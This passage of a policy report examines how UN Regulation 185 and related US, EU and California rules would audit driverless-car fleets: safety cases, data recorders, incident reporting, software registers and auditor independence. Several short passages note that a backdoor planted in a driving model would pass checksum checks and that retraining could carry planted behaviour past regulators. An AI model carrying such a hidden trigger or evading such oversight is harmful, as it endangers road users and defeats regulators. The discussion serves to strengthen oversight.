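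Intent is the hardest thing to prove. A planted fault can look like a training error, and a director who ordered it may have left nothing in writing. The Braunschweig convictions of Volkswagen managers came almost ten years after the scandal broke, even though investigators had incriminating code to examine. A trained network would contain no such code. Prosecutors would need the training data, every saved version of the model and a record of who changed them, and the Act itself does not require an unregulated supplier to keep any of these.

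Sections 24(1) and 24(3) avoid the problem for the regulated companies, but they might encourage managers not to look for faults, because a company cannot withhold information it never had. The reasonable-precautions defence discourages this, because a company that ran no checks would struggle to prove it had been careful. How well this works will depend on which checks the regulations require. The consultation on them closed in March 2026, and the government has not yet published its response.

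## The United Nations rules on automated driving: what a fleet must record and report

Britain has yet to decide which safety checks its driverless-car companies must carry out, but the United Nations has already drawn up a detailed set. Its rules on automated driving, which no manufacturer has to follow yet, would require a company to pass an audit of how it manages safety, argue in writing that its cars are safe, fit a data recorder and keep reporting after the cars go on the road.

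### Adopted in June, not yet in force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules, known as WP.29, voted on the same requirements twice, because its member countries belong to two different treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part in the first vote and unanimously approved UN Regulation 185, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Once one country approves a car under this regulation, the manufacturer can sell it in the other treaty countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 treaty, endorsed Global Technical Regulation 26, the parallel text under a 1998 treaty.

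Regulation 185 is legally still a draft, although the press reported that the rules had been adopted. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told governments that the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object by then. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The regulation should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

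Under Regulation 26, by contrast, each country is expected to start putting some or all of the regulation into national law, and must give written reasons if it decides that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada, for example, still has to write its own rules.

### Auditing the company

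A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The session report is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of an online catalogue of UN vehicle-rule documents.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from design until the last car is retired. An auditor might ask who can take the fleet out of service, or how an engineer's warning reaches the person who writes to the regulator. At Cruise, an engineer's warning did not reach the paralegal who drafted the crash report.

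An audit may establish only that a procedure exists. The drafters are also preparing a guidance document, which WP.29 is expected to vote on in March 2027. One proposal from July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would delete a sentence about ensuring "effective communication channels" and refer only to the channels' existence. Another would replace an expectation that companies actively develop staff competence with a check that training plans exist. Cruise could probably have passed a check that communication channels exist, since its engineers discussed the dragging in a busy internal chat channel within hours.

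### The safety case and the tests

In its safety case, the company must argue that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and provides evidence for each. For example, a company claiming that its cars stop for school buses would have to show that they recognise the buses, that no other driving rule overrides the stop, and that remote staff give correct answers. Waymo failed on the last two. Writing the claims down helps a reviewer notice missing evidence, but only for hazards somebody has thought of.

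The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and driverless-car developers in the United States, supported the global regulation but told NHTSA that nobody can yet measure the human-driver standard. The draft guidance would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard. This is practical while research continues, but it gives a company some influence over the standard it must meet.

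The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The company must also show that its simulator is credible, because one that models braking on wet roads incorrectly could produce thousands of worthless passes. The Alliance considers these provisions too prescriptive because some cover the qualifications of the people who run the simulator. It also objects that the rules don't specify how much testing is enough.

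British officials have found that some requirements in Regulation 185 lack instructions for assessing them, and that some assessments don't correspond to any requirement.

### The data recorder

Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. It logs and timestamps events such as the ADS taking control, braking, or beginning a fallback to a minimal risk condition (the UN calls this a "mitigated risk condition"). Investigators can use the log to determine who or what was driving and whether the car followed the intended procedure. However, the log depends partly on how the software interpreted events, so Cruise's car would have logged a side impact and a pull-over.

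Many cars also have an event data recorder, an older device that stores physical measurements, such as speed, from around the time of a crash. It typically saves a record when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1 km/h. The most serious kind of crash for people outside the car may therefore not trigger the recorder unless it has another trigger, such as the activation of a bonnet that lifts to protect pedestrians.

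According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British list of corrections identifies the recording of remote termination, an outside command that disables the ADS, as missing. Investigators would look for that entry first after a sudden shutdown of the kind Ruter worried about.

### What a company must report from the road

In-service monitoring continues for as long as the cars operate. The manufacturer must report certain events as they occur and submit periodic reports. The draft global regulation sorted the events into "critical" and "significant" occurrences, using thresholds such as an injury that needs medical attention or a vehicle that needs a tow.

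The Alliance warned that somebody who fetches a bandage from a pharmacy could count as injured, and that minor sensor damage can leave a driverless car needing a tow. It asked for the thresholds in NHTSA's Standing General Order instead. The point about bandages is reasonable, but NHTSA's order also counts crashes in which a vehicle needs a tow when an ADS was driving, so its thresholds would not solve the towing problem.

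The draft guidance has a gap that matters more for large fleets. In July the drafters revised their example of a car that fails to reach a minimal risk condition. They removed the text about where the car stops, and the example now covers a car that departs from the response described in its safety case. Under this wording, a car that stops in the fast lane has not failed if its safety case describes that response. The Wuhan robotaxis reportedly stopped as designed, so they might not have counted as failures of this kind. The drafters agreed to return later to cases in which the stopping place contributed to a collision.

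The European Commission proposed in October 2026 that companies should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Britain suggested considering rules for what a car must do when it doesn't receive expected remote support. Both ideas belong to a second phase of work, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars more than a year before that deadline.

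### Identifying the software in a car

Two companion rules from 2021 cover threats that arrive through a car's software. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have an audited system for managing cybersecurity, to watch for attacks and to report on them to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156 does the same for the management of software updates, and it gives inspectors a way to identify the approved software in a car:

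1. The manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software of each regulated system.
2. It keeps a register that links the number to the exact software versions in the car's components. The register includes checksums, short codes calculated from the files that change if anyone alters a file.
3. An inspector reads the number through the car's diagnostic port and looks it up in the register. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer must declare the versions instead.
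4. To confirm that the files are the registered ones, the inspector needs their checksums from the car as well.

The number has to change only when an update affects the car's approval, and the manufacturer is the first to assess whether it does. Two cars with the same number could therefore run different releases. An investigator who suspects that an update caused a series of crashes needs the full register as well as the number from the port.

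A matching checksum also cannot show that the software is harmless. If a supplier planted a backdoor before approval, the approved file in every car would contain it.

According to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained driving model is a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer releases it under Regulation 156. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI models, partly so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would let companies repair faults faster, but a behaviour planted during retraining could then reach the road without any authority having examined that version.

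### Tamper-evident logs and raw data

Regulation 157, a 2021 rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, already requires protection against manipulation of the recorder's data, such as erasure. A tamper-evident log goes further by exposing changes, even those made by the company that owns the data. Each entry includes a checksum of the previous one, and the company sends the latest checksum to the regulator every day. If anyone later alters an old entry, the checksums no longer match. The regulator stores only a few characters a day, and the company's recordings stay private.

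No UN rule appears to require a tamper-evident log or to give outsiders standing access to a fleet's raw sensor data. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions neither safeguard, and describes a monitoring and reporting system in which the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. An authority can demand more material during an approval or an investigation, but it has to know what to ask for. A tamper-evident log would not solve that problem, and it cannot reveal an event the company never entered.

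### Who performs the audits

Under the 1958 treaty, a national approval authority checks the evidence, often with help from a testing company it has designated. The manufacturer chooses which country to apply to. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also apply to countries that accept another country's approval, Britain answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. One weak authority could therefore let a poorly examined fleet into dozens of countries.

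Authorities also charge for the work. The Dutch authority billed Tesla €365,000, and Tesla objected. This kind of pressure is worse when manufacturers can choose their authority.

Companies can also commission audits voluntarily. Waymo hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety-case programme and its remote assistance. Such audits can use UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 that lists what a safety case for an autonomous product must address. It requires an independent assessment, though the assessor may work for the company developing the product if sufficiently independent of the project. It sets no minimum level of driving performance.

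A company that commissions an audit chooses the auditor, agrees the scope and decides how much to publish. An auditor who is too strict may not get the next contract. These audits are still worth having, because an outside auditor can see internal files that no American regulator routinely requests. They would be more convincing if a regulator chose the auditor and collected the fee from the company, and if the auditor published any unresolved objections.

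The auditor should also choose which records to examine. A random sample of 20 remote-assistance answers has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake if one answer in ten is wrong, but only a 2% chance if one in 1,000 is. An audit like this can expose careless procedures, but it is a poor way to find rare failures like the wrong answer from Michigan.

Britain is considering how an authority could approve an ADS separately from the car it is installed in, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for each model of car. British officials warn that the system's supplier might then withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

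### Europe, the United States and California

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks the evidence before launch |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected to enter into force at the end of January 2027 | An approval authority |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Established in June 2026, but each country must write it into its own law | Depends on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | An approval authority |
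| US federal rules | Equipment standards in force, no proposed rule yet on driving behaviour | The manufacturer |
| California's permit rules | In force, with police notices of noncompliance since 1 July 2026 | Two state agencies |

EU rules let a manufacturer register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

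The Alliance argues that audits of internal procedures don't fit the American system of self-certification, because federal standards have to be objective and an audit depends on the auditor's judgement. NHTSA wants its planned tests of driving behaviour to be objective too. In a July 2026 Bloomberg interview, reprinted by Claims Journal, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". NHTSA will first ask for public comments and aims to finish by January 2029.

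A test is easier to cheat when the manufacturer can predict it, and Volkswagen knew exactly what its emissions test would look like. Behavioural tests would let NHTSA check results without trusting a company's paperwork, whereas the UN approach examines a much wider range of situations but relies heavily on documents the company wrote. A regulator would do better to use both and to keep some test scenarios secret until the day of the test.

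NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters cover safety cases, remote assistance and data monitoring. The agency has more power over vehicles that need an exemption from the equipment standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes permissions that the agency can change as a fleet grows or a safety problem appears. The agency could use these permissions to demand better data, but a company whose cars meet the existing standards doesn't need an exemption.

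A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires a company to direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. The state DMV's revised regulations, first proposed in April 2025, also require companies to report some events that do not involve a crash, such as hard braking and cars getting stuck. Reports of stuck cars would have covered much of what happened during San Francisco's power cut.

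### Cost, privacy and the limits of reporting

Companies object to the cost of these requirements, and the Alliance particularly dislikes having to report the same crash through several systems. A common report format would remove much of the duplication. Audit costs are harder to spread over a small fleet. If an operator's audits cost $2 million a year, one with 4,000 cars would pay $500 per car, while a newcomer with 50 cars would pay $40,000 per car. Regulators could require less auditing of smaller fleets, though these can have dangerous faults too.

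A driverless car's cameras also film people who never chose to ride in one, along with their homes and number plates. A permanent archive of a city's streets would attract police forces, advertisers and thieves. The log of driving events contains no pictures, but in the Cruise case it was video that showed regulators the car had dragged a pedestrian. A reasonable compromise is to keep full video only from the minutes around a collision, a near miss or an unexplained stop, and to record who opens it. The operator could then lose evidence of behaviour that nobody recognised as dangerous at the time.

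Requiring more reports may not tell regulators more. NHTSA trimmed its order in 2025 partly because some types of crash report seldom led to any follow-up, and near misses would be far more numerous than crashes. European Commission researchers tested warning measures on recorded American driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure they reported, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time.

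A measure with this score might flag 80% of dangerous drives and 20% of normal ones. If 100 of a fleet's million drives were dangerous, the measure would catch 80 of them and raise about 200,000 false alarms. Reading those at a minute each would take one person about two years. Authorities would therefore need software to group the warnings by place, situation and software version, and could then examine the groups that grew after an update. The recordings came from human drivers, so the measures may work differently on an ADS.

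Companies may also tune their cars to do well on whatever the authority measures. A car that keeps a large gap from the vehicle ahead by braking sharply would score well on following distance, but the driver behind might hit it. An operator could reduce its count of towed vehicles by sending staff to drive damaged cars away.

The EU's valet-parking rules leave a similar opening, because the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user its system will detect and react to. But the rules also let the approval authority set the pass criteria and demand extra test scenarios. An authority could place a smaller dummy behind a parked car, or change the scenario without warning the manufacturer.
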